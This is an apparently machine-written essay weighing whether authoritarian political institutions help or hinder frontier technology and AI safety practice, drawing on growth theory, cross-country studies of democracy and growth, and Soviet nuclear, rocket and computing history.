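# Do authoritarian political institutions help or hinder frontier technology and AI safety practice?

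## The argument that institutions good for catching up fail at the frontier

Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether authoritarian government helps or hinders technological progress, and there is historical evidence for both sides. The Soviet Union industrialised quickly under one-party rule and put the first satellite into orbit, then fell far behind in computing. South Korea grew fast under military-backed rulers and kept growing after it became a democracy. China has never held a competitive national election under Communist rule, and its companies now train some of the world's most capable AI models.

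The older question is whether authoritarian rule holds a country back once it has to invent and can no longer copy. AI adds the question of whether state power over AI companies makes their products safer. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards, report failures and sometimes hold back a release, and a government with enough power over a company can make it do more or less of this.

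A popular view, based on serious growth theory, is that authoritarian institutions suit a country that is copying technology but fail one that is inventing it. However, the theory is about banks, subsidies and managers, and applying it to dictatorships requires a separate and much weaker argument.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Authoritarian institutions are political rules under which fair elections cannot remove the people in power, and courts, parliament and the press only weakly limit them. Real regimes vary by degree, but Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) classify every country as either a dictatorship or a democracy, and admit that this uses Occam's razor "rather brutally and heroically".

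State direction means a government chooses technical goals and decides who gets money to pursue them. Democracies do a good deal of this too. State control is a government's power to compel, delay, forbid or reshape what a company does. Safety practice is what a developer does to find and limit harm from its models, through testing, safeguards, outside review, incident reporting and decisions to delay, so it can differ widely between two companies under the same government.

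A country can score high on one of these measures and low on another. South Korea under Park Chung-hee, who took power in a coup in 1961 and ruled until 1979, scores high on every political measure. From 1972 voters could no longer choose the president directly, and government-controlled banks steered cheap credit to favoured firms in steel, ships and chemicals. Singapore is harder to classify. One party has governed since 1959, and the press and courts seldom check it, but its growth relied heavily on foreign multinationals that brought their own technology and made most of their own technical choices. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the United States was a democracy that directed technology about as heavily as any government has. Its elected government picked one technical goal, spent about two billion dollars on it and hid it from nearly all of Congress.

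People often credit or blame authoritarianism for the effects of state direction. If a Chinese subsidy programme wastes money, the subsidies themselves may be the cause, and a democracy running the same programme might waste just as much.

### Gerschenkron and the advantage of coming late

The argument about catching up starts with Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard. He first set out its central ideas in a 1951 essay for a conference in Chicago (Fishlow 2003, *Review of Gerschenkron 1962*). In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that a late start itself changed how a country industrialised, including how fast. He was disputing a view he traced to Marx, that backward countries would follow the same path as advanced ones. He considered this view half true, since Germany did broadly follow England's path.

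A latecomer lacks things that the early industrialisers had, such as private savings, experienced entrepreneurs and skilled workers, and finds substitutes for them. Fishlow calls this systematic substitution for supposed prerequisites the central notion of the whole work. In Germany, large banks took the place of scattered private investors. In Russia, which was further behind, the state raised the capital. The latecomer also has one advantage, because others have already worked out which machines are worth building. It mostly needs to raise money and spend it steadily on a large scale, which a big bank or a determined ministry can do rather well.

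After 1945 South Korea and Japan, which was a democracy, followed something like this pattern, with long-term ties between banks and firms, very large conglomerates, subsidised loans and governments that pushed exports.

### Why the recipe stops working

*Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) turned Gerschenkron's insight into a formal theory. The frontier is the best technology in use anywhere in the world at a given time. In the theory, firms can raise productivity by adopting technology from the frontier or by inventing their own, and different things help them succeed at each.

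Consider a steel mill of a type that already runs in ten other countries. An established firm with an average manager and a patient lender will probably get it working, and a second mill will go better than the first. Replacing the manager every two years in search of a genius would mostly cause delay. Now consider a product that nobody has made before. Most attempts will fail, nobody knows in advance which, and much of the return comes from finding the few good managers and projects and closing the rest. A lender who never closes anything does modest damage to the steel mill and a great deal to the new product. (Economists call the expectation of rescue a soft budget constraint.)

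Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish two strategies. An investment-based strategy keeps existing firms and managers in place and maximises investment, but selects weakly among them. An innovation-based strategy has younger firms, shorter relationships, less investment and tougher selection. They find that backward economies may leave the investment-based strategy too early, so subsidies and limits on competition can help for a time. This supports industrial policy more than people who cite the result sometimes suggest. But the same policies make it more likely that the country later fails to switch strategies and never converges to the frontier.

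A stripped-down version of the model fits on one line:

a′ = (η + γa) / (1 + g)

Here a is the country's productivity as a share of productivity at the frontier. Economists call this share the distance to frontier, although a higher number means a country is closer. The symbol a′ is the same share one period later, and g is the rate at which the frontier advances. The gain from adoption, η, does not depend on a, because any country can draw on all the world's technology. The gain from innovation, γ, multiplies a, because a country innovates on top of what it already knows. As a rises, the γ term makes up more of the total, so being good at innovation matters more.

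The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the trade-off and are not estimates by Acemoglu and colleagues or anyone else. The frontier advances by 2% a period, so g = 0.02.

| | Investment-based policy | Innovation-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from adoption, η | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gain from innovation, γ | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| One period after a = 0.30 | 0.451 | 0.403 |
| One period after a = 0.75 | 0.760 | 0.787 |
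| Level at which a stops rising | 0.78 | 1.00 |

For the poor country at 0.30, investment-based policy gives (0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 1.02 = 0.451, well above the (0.15 + 0.87 × 0.30) / 1.02 = 0.403 from innovation-based policy. At 0.75 the ranking reverses, with investment-based policy giving (0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75) / 1.02 = 0.760 and innovation-based policy giving (0.15 + 0.87 × 0.75) / 1.02 = 0.787. The policies tie where 0.25 + 0.70a = 0.15 + 0.87a, at a = 0.59. Each policy's ceiling is the value at which a′ equals a, or η / (1 + g − γ). That is 0.25 / 0.32 = 0.78 for investment-based policy and 0.15 / 0.15 = 1 for innovation-based policy.

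Suppose two countries in this example both start at 0.30 and never change policy, but only one has an investment-based policy. That country passes 0.59 in the third period and would gain by switching from then on. Yet it stays ahead of the other through the sixth period, when both are at about 0.73, and falls behind only in the seventh, at 0.747 against 0.770. Someone comparing the two in the fifth period would conclude that investment-based policy was better, although it had stopped being the better choice two periods earlier. A good growth record is therefore weak evidence that a country's institutions still suit it.

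In this example, a country stuck at 0.78 still grows at 2% a period forever, as fast as the frontier, but never closes the gap. The theory therefore claims only that a country can stay behind the frontier, not that it will stop growing. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) builds a newer model in which every country also ends up growing at the frontier's rate, and its institutions determine its relative position. Even the permanent gap is only a possibility. Economic traps of this kind are often discussed under the name "middle-income trap", and *Growth Strategies to Avoid the Middle-Income Trap*, by the economists who proposed that idea, states that they meant a possible trap, not an inevitable one.

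Investment-based policy does worse near the frontier because the example gives it a γ of 0.70, so the conclusion is built into the numbers. Whether large subsidised firms are bad at innovation is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between industries. Also, a measures a country's average productivity relative to the frontier, and a country with a low average can still have one industry at the frontier. For that industry, the calculation at 0.75 is more relevant than the one at 0.30. China's AI companies are in roughly that position.

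### The missing premise

The equation does not include elections, courts or a free press. Autocracies and democracies can each pursue either investment-based or innovation-based policy, and Japan pursued investment-based policy as a democracy. Concluding that autocracies fail at the frontier requires the further claim that they are worse than democracies at abandoning a policy whose beneficiaries defend it.

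The distance-to-frontier theory only partly supports the claim that authoritarian institutions hinder innovation at the frontier. The working paper *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2002) adds that a country is more likely to get stuck when the firms that gain from existing policies can bribe politicians to keep them. That explains why a bad policy might last, but firms bribe politicians under every kind of regime.

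Work on why rulers turn down growth offers a better candidate for the missing premise. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that a ruler may block new technology, even though it would give him a richer country to tax, because he could lose power as a result. They call this the political replacement effect. New industries enrich people outside the ruling group and create unrest in places where the ruler's soldiers are not prepared for it. A ruler who loses power can no longer tax the larger economy, and nobody can credibly promise to compensate him afterwards.

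In the model, a ruler decides whether to admit a technology that multiplies output by α. Citizens then decide whether to remove him, weighing the income they could expect under a challenger against the cost of the upheaval. The ruler's advantage as incumbent is μ if he admits the technology and kμ, with k greater than 1, if he blocks it. (The letter k replaces the paper's γ, which has a different meaning in the growth model.) His chance of keeping power is ½ + μ if he admits the technology and ½ + kμ − (α − 1) if he blocks it, with both kept between 0 and 1. The α − 1 is subtracted because citizens resent a ruler who keeps them poor. He blocks the technology when his chance of survival without it is greater than α times his chance with it.

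Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the technology raises output by 10% and that k is 2. A ruler with no incumbency advantage (μ = 0) has a 50% chance of surviving if he innovates and a 40% chance if he does not, so he innovates. A ruler with a very large advantage (μ = 0.5) is safe either way, so he innovates for the extra output. A ruler with an intermediate advantage (μ = 0.3) has an 80% chance of surviving if he innovates and is certain to survive if he does not. He blocks the technology because innovating has an expected payoff of 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, compared with 1 if he blocks it.

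So political competition does not always have the same effect. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret nineteenth-century Europe this way. British landowners and, after about 1850, the Prussian landed nobility felt secure enough to accept factories. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary did not, and Gerschenkron himself wrote that in Austria-Hungary the state came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". On an index of industrial output per head that puts Britain in 1900 at 100, Germany rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913, while Russia rose from 8 to 20. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretation speculative, since a handful of countries is too few to rule out other causes. But it is hard to fit with a simple rule about autocracy, because the German Empire was not a democracy but industrialised very quickly.

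Foreign danger also weakens a ruler's motive to block new technology. A backward country is easier to invade, and a ruler who loses a war may lose power. Russia's rulers began to support industrialization after their defeat in the Crimean War, and Japan's did so after American and European warships appeared. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that fear of communism may have had the same effect on the elites of South Korea and Taiwan. By this logic, a government that believes it is in a technology race with a stronger rival has less reason than most to block new technology.

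Another argument for the premise concerns the firms themselves. *The Form of Property Rights* (Acemoglu, 2003) compares a democracy with an oligarchy, a society in which the major producers hold political power. The producers protect their own property, but they also tend to raise barriers against new entrepreneurs, as the published version, *Oligarchic Versus Democratic Societies* (Acemoglu, 2008), explains. Democracy taxes producers more heavily but tends to leave entry open. The oligarchy can be richer at first. Over time, though, the people best at running businesses are less and less likely to be the existing owners, so the barriers do more harm and the democracy becomes richer. The inequality that oligarchy creates also helps keep the oligarchs in power after their rule has begun to harm everyone else.

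The popular argument depends on this pattern of an early lead followed by decline. But an oligarchy in this sense is a government of producers, which is not the same as an autocracy. A ruling party that can humble its richest businessmen might push through a change that they hate.

The main objection to this argument is that lobbies block change in democracies too. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson cite findings from Italy that larger firms are more likely to have political connections and to survive, but less likely to innovate. They also cite findings from the United States that inventors who join large established firms earn more and then invent less. Acemoglu and Robinson offer a partial answer. A group that expects to keep its political power can let change happen and then tax the proceeds, so the groups likely to block change are those that would lose power and not just money. British landowners,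 for example, tolerated industry even though it lowered the value of their land. This is persuasive for a ruling class but less so for a carmaker with good lobbyists, which may be able to stop a reform but cannot tax its rivals.

South Korea is a useful check on the argument because its political system changed before its economic one. Free presidential elections began in 1987. Using a census of Korean manufacturing firms from 1992 to 2003, Aghion and colleagues reported on VoxEU that productivity was flat or falling before the financial crisis of 1997–98, especially in the chaebol, the family-run conglomerates that had flourished under Park. Rapid productivity growth resumed after the reforms of 1998. In the early 1990s South Korea filed an eighth as many patent applications in the United States as Germany did; by 2015 it filed 30% more than Germany. Ates and Shim note that South Korea had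 reached high-income status by the mid-2000s without falling into a middle-income trap.

The investment-based system thus outlived the dictatorship by a decade, until a financial crisis and the conditions attached to an international rescue broke it. Elections alone had not been enough. But the president who carried out the reforms was a long-time opposition leader who had just won an election and owed the conglomerates less than his predecessors had. An autocracy has no regular way of bringing such a person to power. This history seems to support only a modest version of the premise, that a change of leadership makes it easier to abandon old policies and that autocracies change leaders less easily.

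Some autocracies may be able to innovate without political freedom. The political scientist Jennifer Lind uses the term "smart authoritarianism" for rule that keeps political control while allowing enough economic freedom for innovation. In the replacement model, rulers block innovations that threaten their hold on power, so they have no motive to block technologies that strengthen it, such as better surveillance.

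### Two claims about safety

The argument so far is about how well a country innovates. How carefully companies there innovate is a separate question, and people disagree about whether the state's power over companies makes them more or less careful.

One claim is that state control makes AI safer. A company that delays a release to run more tests loses customers to a rival that does not, so even a cautious developer has reason to hurry. A government can remove that pressure by imposing the same delay on everyone. It can require dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and block the release of models that do badly. Democracies already regulate medicines and aircraft this way. An authoritarian state, on this view, can do it faster, with fewer lawsuits and less lobbying. The claim depends on the government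 using its power to prevent serious harm. A regulator with complete power over releases might use it to control political speech and never test whether models could help build weapons.

The opposing claim is that authoritarian control suppresses the bad news that safety depends on. Someone has to notice a failure, report it upwards and, often, warn people outside the organisation who face the same danger. If officials punish people for reporting embarrassing failures, everyone in that chain has a reason to soften the message, and nobody outside can correct it where the press is weak.

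Secrecy can do this in a democracy too. During the Manhattan Project, the army did not tell most workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plants in Tennessee what they were making. Visiting scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory found that the staff, who did not know the physics, were storing uranium in ways that could have set off a chain reaction. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled having to insist on permission to explain the danger to them.

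Both claims can be true of the same country, whose government may have the power to stop a dangerous model but no reliable way of learning that it is dangerous. If control mainly helps, we would expect states with more of it to require tests for serious harms and sometimes to hold back a release because of the results. If control mainly suppresses bad news, we would expect accidents in those states to come to light late, often through foreigners or leaks, and their companies to publish less about what went wrong.

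## What comparisons across countries show

If authoritarian institutions suit countries that are catching up but not those at the frontier, autocracies should grow at least as fast as democracies among poor countries and in backward industries, but more slowly close to the frontier. Economists have tested this with data on single industries and on whole countries, and the two kinds of data give different results.

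### Advanced and backward industries

Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi (2007) ran the most direct test in *Democracy, Technology, and Growth*, using data on 28 manufacturing industries in 180 countries between 1964 and 2003. They measured democracy with Polity IV, which scores how openly a country chooses its leaders, how tightly other institutions constrain them and how freely people compete for power. They judged how advanced each industry was by comparing it with the same industry in the leading country. They then estimated each industry's growth over five and ten years, after removing the average differences between countries, industries and periods.

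"Democracy, Technology, and Growth" finds that democracy is better for an industry's growth the closer that industry is to the technological frontier, and the relationship is statistically significant. Political rights go with faster growth in advanced industries, but make no difference or go with slower growth in backward ones. This might explain why earlier studies of whole economies found little effect from democracy, since gains in some industries would offset losses in others.

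Aghion and colleagues explain the pattern through the entry of new firms. Politicians who answer to voters have less scope to protect established companies, so democracies tend to have much lower barriers to entry, and newcomers matter most where growth depends on new products. A small model makes the logic explicit. Suppose an inventor with a better product gets into the market with probability β, which is higher in a democracy. Inventors know the odds, so their effort also rises in proportion to β. The chance that an industry gains a better producer in a given period is then cβ², where c depends on profits and the cost of research. Industries behind the frontier move up one step automatically, by copying. If a share m of industries is at the frontier and each step raises productivity by a fraction s, then

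growth = (1 + s)(1 + m·s·cβ²) / (1 + m·s) − 1

With the invented values s = 0.1 and c = 0.8, a country whose industries are all behind the frontier (m = 0) grows by 10% a period whatever β is. A country whose industries are all at the frontier (m = 1) grows by 8% if nobody blocks entry (β = 1) but by only 2% if half of successful inventors are blocked (β = 0.5). Halving β cuts growth to a quarter because inventors try half as hard and half of those who succeed still can't enter the market.

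The model adds the political term that the distance-to-frontier equation lacked, but only by assuming that democracy is just freedom of entry. Freer entry never lowers growth in the model, so the model also cannot explain why democracy would harm backward industries.

Separate evidence for the economic half of the argument comes from Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006), who compared growth between 1960 and 2000 in countries where registering a firm takes many days and countries where it takes few. Slow registration did no visible harm in countries far from the technological frontier, but did increasing harm in countries closer to it. The comparison did not include regime type.

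Zuazu-Bermejo (2015), in *Political Institutions, Technology and Growth*, repeated the industry test with finer data on 61 manufacturing industries in 89 countries from 1990 to 2010. In her first estimates, one extra point on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, is associated with 2.4 percentage points more annual output growth in an industry at the frontier, and 0.99 points more in an industry at the average distance from it. These sizes are hard to take literally, because they imply that a country that moved up ten points would add 24 percentage points to the annual growth of its industries at the frontier. Her output figures are in current US dollars, so they also reflect inflation and exchange rates, which tend to swing when a country's politics changes.

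Her preferred method also accounts for an industry's own past growth. With this method, she finds that one extra point on Freedom House's seven-point scale of political rights adds 1.6 percentage points at the frontier. The effect is zero at a distance of 0.17 from the frontier and negative beyond that. She measures distance as one minus the ratio of the logarithm of the industry's value added per worker to the logarithm of the same figure for the world's best industry of its kind. If the best industry adds $200,000 per worker, an industry at a distance of 0.17 adds about $25,000, or an eighth as much.

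Under the theory, the reversal should come much later, because an industry with an eighth of the leader's productivity still has a great deal to copy. Either democracy starts to help long before invention becomes important, or the estimate reflects something other than the need to invent.

The evidence on whether democracy works by making it easier for firms to enter an industry is also mixed. Aghion and colleagues measured ease of entry by the number of establishments in an industry, while Zuazu-Bermejo used the World Bank's count of the official steps needed to start a business. Each extra step is associated with about 1.5 percentage points less output growth. Once she includes this count, the effect of the Polity score is no longer distinguishable from zero, as we would expect if democracy worked by easing entry. But the count begins only in 2004, which leaves seven years of data, and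 the effects of political rights and civil liberties remain when it is included. Easier entry probably explains some of democracy's effect, but not all of it.

### Countries that became democracies

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues studied how a change in political system affects a country's economy. They classified 175 countries as democratic or not in each year from 1960 to 2010. To count as a democracy, a country generally needed a positive Polity score and a Freedom House rating of at least "partially free". They counted 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it.

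The main statistical trap is that countries tend to democratise after an economic slump. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore starts from an unusually bad year, and some of the recovery would have come anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues dealt with this in three ways:

- They predicted each country's GDP per head from its own recent past and its permanent characteristics, and measured how far democratisers departed from the prediction. Income ended up about 20% higher after 25 years.
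- They reweighted the countries that stayed undemocratic so that their recent economic history resembled that of the democratisers. This gave 20–25%.
- They used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves. A wave among neighbours with a similar political history makes a country more likely to democratise for reasons unrelated to its own economic prospects. This gave about 25%.

A gain of 20% over 25 years is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The gain was similar at different levels of development, but larger where more people had been to secondary school. It seemed to come through investment, schooling, health, economic reforms and less unrest. Acemoglu and colleagues say their results do not support the common claim that democracy holds back poor countries. They cite Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi as an example of that claim.

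The 20% estimate may well be too high. Eberhardt (2021), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, used the same definition of democracy and the same years but let the effect of democracy differ by country, and found an average gain of about 10%. Three other yes-or-no definitions gave gains of 7% to 12%. He also found that the estimate based on regional waves stops being statistically significant if one drops just 3% to 7% of the observations. However, he found no evidence that democracy helps growth only in rich countries, which agrees with the 2019 paper on the point that matters most here.

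Classifying countries as either democracies or autocracies also hides the regimes in between. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2022) studied 162 countries from 1960 to 2018 and found that intermediate regimes do worse than both democracies and autocracies. Having an intermediate regime lowers long-run GDP per head by about 20%, mainly because of political instability. A partial move from autocracy to democracy could therefore make a country poorer, even if a full transition would make it richer.

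### Whether both results can be right

If authoritarian rule helps countries catch up but holds them back near the frontier, poor countries should gain little from becoming democratic, or lose, while richer ones should gain a lot. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* finds roughly the same gain for both. This is mostly evidence against the claim that authoritarian rule helps countries catch up. If poor autocracies would have grown faster as democracies, then those that grew quickly did so despite their politics. Autocracy could still be a handicap near the frontier, but it would also be one for poor countries.

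The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because an industry can shrink while the economy as a whole grows. Suppose a new democracy lets rivals compete with a protected textile industry, and half of the old mills close. The industry shrinks, so democracy looks harmful in Aghion and colleagues' data. But if the workers find jobs elsewhere and their children get better schools, the country may still end up richer, and both studies' measurements would be correct.

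The industry studies can draw on lasting differences between countries, such as whether advanced industries outgrow backward ones by a wider margin in Sweden than in Saudi Arabia, whereas the 2019 estimates come from countries that changed regime. Decades of stable democracy might produce open markets that a new democracy does not have. South Korea's conglomerates, for example, kept their privileges for ten years after free elections began.

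Finally, most of the regime changes happened in countries far from the technological frontier. Eberhardt counts 103 democratisations in the 2019 data and notes that 60% took place in countries with less than half the median income for that year. "Similar at different levels of development" therefore means similar across the levels at which countries usually democratise. The result provides little evidence about what would happen if an advanced industrial autocracy democratised.

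The country studies find no authoritarian advantage in catching up. They deserve more weight on this question than the industry studies because they cover whole economies and use several methods.

Dependence on a few industries is a rival explanation for why some autocracies boom and then stall. Cuberes and Jerzmanowski (2008), in *Democracy, Diversification, and Growth Reversals*, found that trend growth swings more sharply and more often in non-democracies. They suggest that high entry barriers leave these economies dependent on fewer industries, so a downturn in one does more damage. Under this explanation, a stall can follow a boom at any distance from the frontier.

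### Patents and the flow of information

Growth is an indirect measure of invention, so some researchers have looked at patents. In *Does democracy cause innovation?*, Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) tested whether democracy increases innovation. They call this the Popper hypothesis, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that societies open to criticism were better at finding and correcting errors. Using data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010, they compared changes in patenting in countries that democratised with changes elsewhere. Democracies innovate more than autocracies, but the researchers found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, their originality or how often later patents cited them. Perhaps the things that make a country inventive, such as wealth or good universities, are also more common in democracies.

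The finding is not settled. In *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues analyzed patent and trademark applications from 132 countries between 1980 and 2017 using a different statistical method, and found that democracy promotes innovation.

Patents are a poor measure for this purpose. Eberhardt points out that comparable figures are hard to assemble across countries and that people in less developed countries patent little, so a poor country can become more inventive without any change in its patent count. Government subsidies can also inflate the count. Chinese local governments began subsidising applications around 1999, and a firm that splits one invention into three applications to collect more money looks three times as inventive. Citation counts correct for some of this, but they cover only patented inventions, and AI companies keep many of their training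 methods secret or publish them as papers. The null result of Gao and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that politics does not matter.

Knutsen (2015), in *Why Democracies Outgrow Autocracies in the Long Run*, examined technology-driven economic growth instead of patents. He argues that dictators restrict civil liberties and the spread of information for the same reason that rulers in the replacement model block new technology, and that these restrictions slow technological change. His data cover most of the world, and some series go back to the early nineteenth century. He finds that democracy raises both technology-driven growth and overall growth, even after allowing for permanent differences between countries and for the possibility that growth affects democracy. But technology-driven growth includes copying as well as inventing, so this looks more like a general advantage for democracies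 than one confined to the frontier.

*Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) also finds that information matters. Democracy affects innovation indirectly, mainly through how well a society processes information and less through pro-market institutions. This fits poorly with the entry explanation. It would also be a problem for smart authoritarianism, which frees markets more readily than speech. But a careful censor might be able to suppress political news without restricting the information engineers use, and national data on civil liberties cannot easily separate the two kinds of restriction.

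### Few rich autocracies and only one China

Testing the frontier half of the argument requires comparing rich democracies with rich autocracies, but there are hardly any rich autocracies. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) noted that every member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, was then a democracy. Apart from Singapore, the rich autocracies have mostly been oil exporters. Oil can also distort the industry studies, because a modern refinery in the Gulf has very high value added per worker and may count as near the frontier even though foreign firms designed it.

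Political systems also change slowly. A method that compares countries with their own past relies on those that switched, some of which did so repeatedly. Argentina became democratic in 1973, had a coup in 1976 and became democratic again in 1983. China did not switch between 1960 and 2010, so it appears in the 2019 study only as one of the countries that democratisers are compared with. In an unweighted sample, it counts for no more than a small island state.

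China matters far more than that for advanced technology. It is the only autocracy with companies near the frontier in many industries, and most of that progress came after these data end. In 2010 its income per head, adjusted for prices, was about a fifth of the American level. If China does unusually well, it could be an exception to a real rule or a sign that the rule does not apply to very large countries with strong universities, and regressions on other countries cannot show which. The Soviet Union, the other autocracy that competed with the United States across many technologies, is also largely missing, because the World Bank's income figures for Russia begin only at the end of the Soviet period.

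## The Soviet Union: atomic weapons, rockets and computers

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It did far worse in computing. Chan (2015) cites an estimate that in 1986 the United States had about 1.3 million mainframes and minicomputers and the Soviet Union about 10,000. The same party ruled throughout, so dictatorship alone cannot explain why the country did much better at some technologies than others.

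### The bomb

The Soviet bomb project began with good physicists and very little money. By 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of material. That October a spy sent Moscow a British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible, but nobody acted on it. The historian David Holloway gives two reasons in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018): the German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in 1942, and in early 1945 it still employed at most about a thousand people. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American bomb but felt no urgency, even when the Americans were about to test it.

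After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's top priority. He set up a special committee of nine, including two physicists, and a new directorate to manage the reactors and plants. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, met Stalin in January 1946. Kurchatov (1946) wrote in *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* that Stalin told him not to look for the cheapest paths and talked of giving scientists country houses and cars. By 1951 the project occupied more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Shamberg (2001) credits central planning in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* with letting the leadership concentrate people, materials and money on one goal in a country the war had devastated.

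Spies also removed much of the uncertainty. In June 1946 the Soviet government approved plans for two bombs, which the archive's notes describe as analogues of the American plutonium and uranium bombs (USSR Council of Ministers, 1946). Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in seminars and let them work out the physics themselves. How much the spying mattered is still disputed. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) deny that spies deserve the credit for the bomb, and Holloway thinks the physicists could have built one without stolen information, though more slowly.

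Stolen designs can also mislead, as they did in the Soviet hydrogen bomb program. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on early ideas for an American design that turned out to be unworkable. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet scientists kept working on a version of that design, which they called the "tube", until early 1954. But they were also pursuing a different design by Andrei Sakharov, the "layer cake", which they tested successfully in August 1953.

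### Rockets

The rocket programme also began with a copy, a Soviet version of the German V-2 that flew in 1948. But the R-7, which launched Sputnik, was an original design by Sergei Korolev's bureau. It was the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile, and it flew successfully in August 1957, before any American equivalent. The R-7 is evidence that an authoritarian state can develop original technology as well as copy it.

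The goal, however, was unusually clear. The army wanted a missile that could carry a heavy nuclear warhead to the United States, engineers understood the basic physics, and a test flight showed within minutes whether a rocket worked.

Korolev's rocket bureau also competed with those of Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomey for missile contracts. His R-7 made a poor weapon because it took hours to fuel, and the army came to rely instead on missiles such as Yangel's R-16, which used storable propellants.

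Rivalry worked less well in the race to the moon, where every approach was very expensive. In the mid-1960s the government split its lunar effort between Korolev and Chelomey. Korolev also quarrelled with the leading engine designer, Valentin Glushko, over which fuel to use. Korolev's moon rocket, the N1, failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972.

### From original computers to copies of IBM's

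Soviet computing started well. Sergei Lebedev had a computer running in Kyiv by 1951, only a few years after the first British and American machines. In 1958 Nikolai Brusentsov's team in Moscow built the Setun, which calculated in base three instead of the usual base two. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* describes many such original designs.

In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. The Soviet government decided to copy it. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior scientific official leaked the decision in about 1964, while the official history dates it to December 1969. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, use declassified files to show that by 1967 the leadership had accepted that earlier efforts had failed and that the gap with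 advanced countries was growing. They conclude that the interests of individual ministries prevailed, and that the government underestimated the importance of computers and ignored the alternatives that leading scientists proposed.

Copying IBM's computers was a reasonable idea because it promised to save design work and let Soviet users run software written for those machines. The Soviet Union and its allies built a family of compatible computers, known as Ryad. But the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* judged the effort to be in serious trouble and at least three years late. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) was more positive, calling the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards but still of considerable economic and political importance.

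The first Soviet atomic bomb was also a copy, but it succeeded because a bomb can destroy a city even if it is four years behind the American one. Computers have to compete with the machines already in use, and one that is four years behind is slower and more expensive. By the time Ryad machines appeared, IBM had moved on to the System/370.

### Zelenograd

Computers also needed integrated circuits, or chips, which put many electronic components on one piece of material. The Soviet government created a research centre for them at Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow. Alexander Shokin, who ran the electronics industry, won over the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in May 1962 by showing him a tiny radio and a small control computer at a Leningrad design bureau. The head of that bureau, Filipp Staros, was really Alfred Sarant, an American engineer who, according to Physics Today (1985), had belonged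 to the same Communist Party cell as the executed spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The government issued the decree creating the centre that August. By 1971 the centre employed 12,800 people, and by 1976 it was part of a group of 39 enterprises in several cities that employed almost 80,000.

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, contrasts Zelenograd's central control with Silicon Valley's decentralised experiments. People who worked at Zelenograd give a more favourable account. Malashevich and Malashevich, in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, claim that between 1964 and 1980 the centre's designs were never more than three years behind the world's best. For example, Intel released a 4-kilobit memory chip in 1974, and the Zelenograd plant Angstrem followed with one in 1975.

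They may be too generous, since one of them worked for Angstrem and we can't tell from a first release date how many chips worked or what they cost. But they admit that the country lagged far behind in chip volume. The government did not pay for enough factories, so the research plants had to take on mass production, which left them less capacity to develop new processes. If this account is right, a shortage of factories held back Soviet chips at least as much as a shortage of ideas.

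### A national network that ministries blocked

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed the All-State Automated System of Management (OGAS), a plan to run the Soviet economy through a computer network. The P2P Foundation's *OGAS* describes a design with a computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other cities and up to 20,000 terminals in important workplaces, all linked by existing telephone lines.

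Engineers could have built at least part of this network. Historian Benjamin Peters told the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) that the Soviet military had working computer networks throughout the period. But a nationwide network for economic data would have changed which ministries controlled that data, and officials feared it would upset the balance of power between ministries. The proposal reached the Politburo, the party's top committee, on 1 October 1970, when both the party leader and the prime minister were away. According to Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*, the meeting neither fully rejected nor approved it. The next party congress endorsed only local systems.

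An earlier advocate, the army computing specialist Anatoly Kitov, fared worse. He lost his party membership and his army post after proposing his own network, as TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* recounts.

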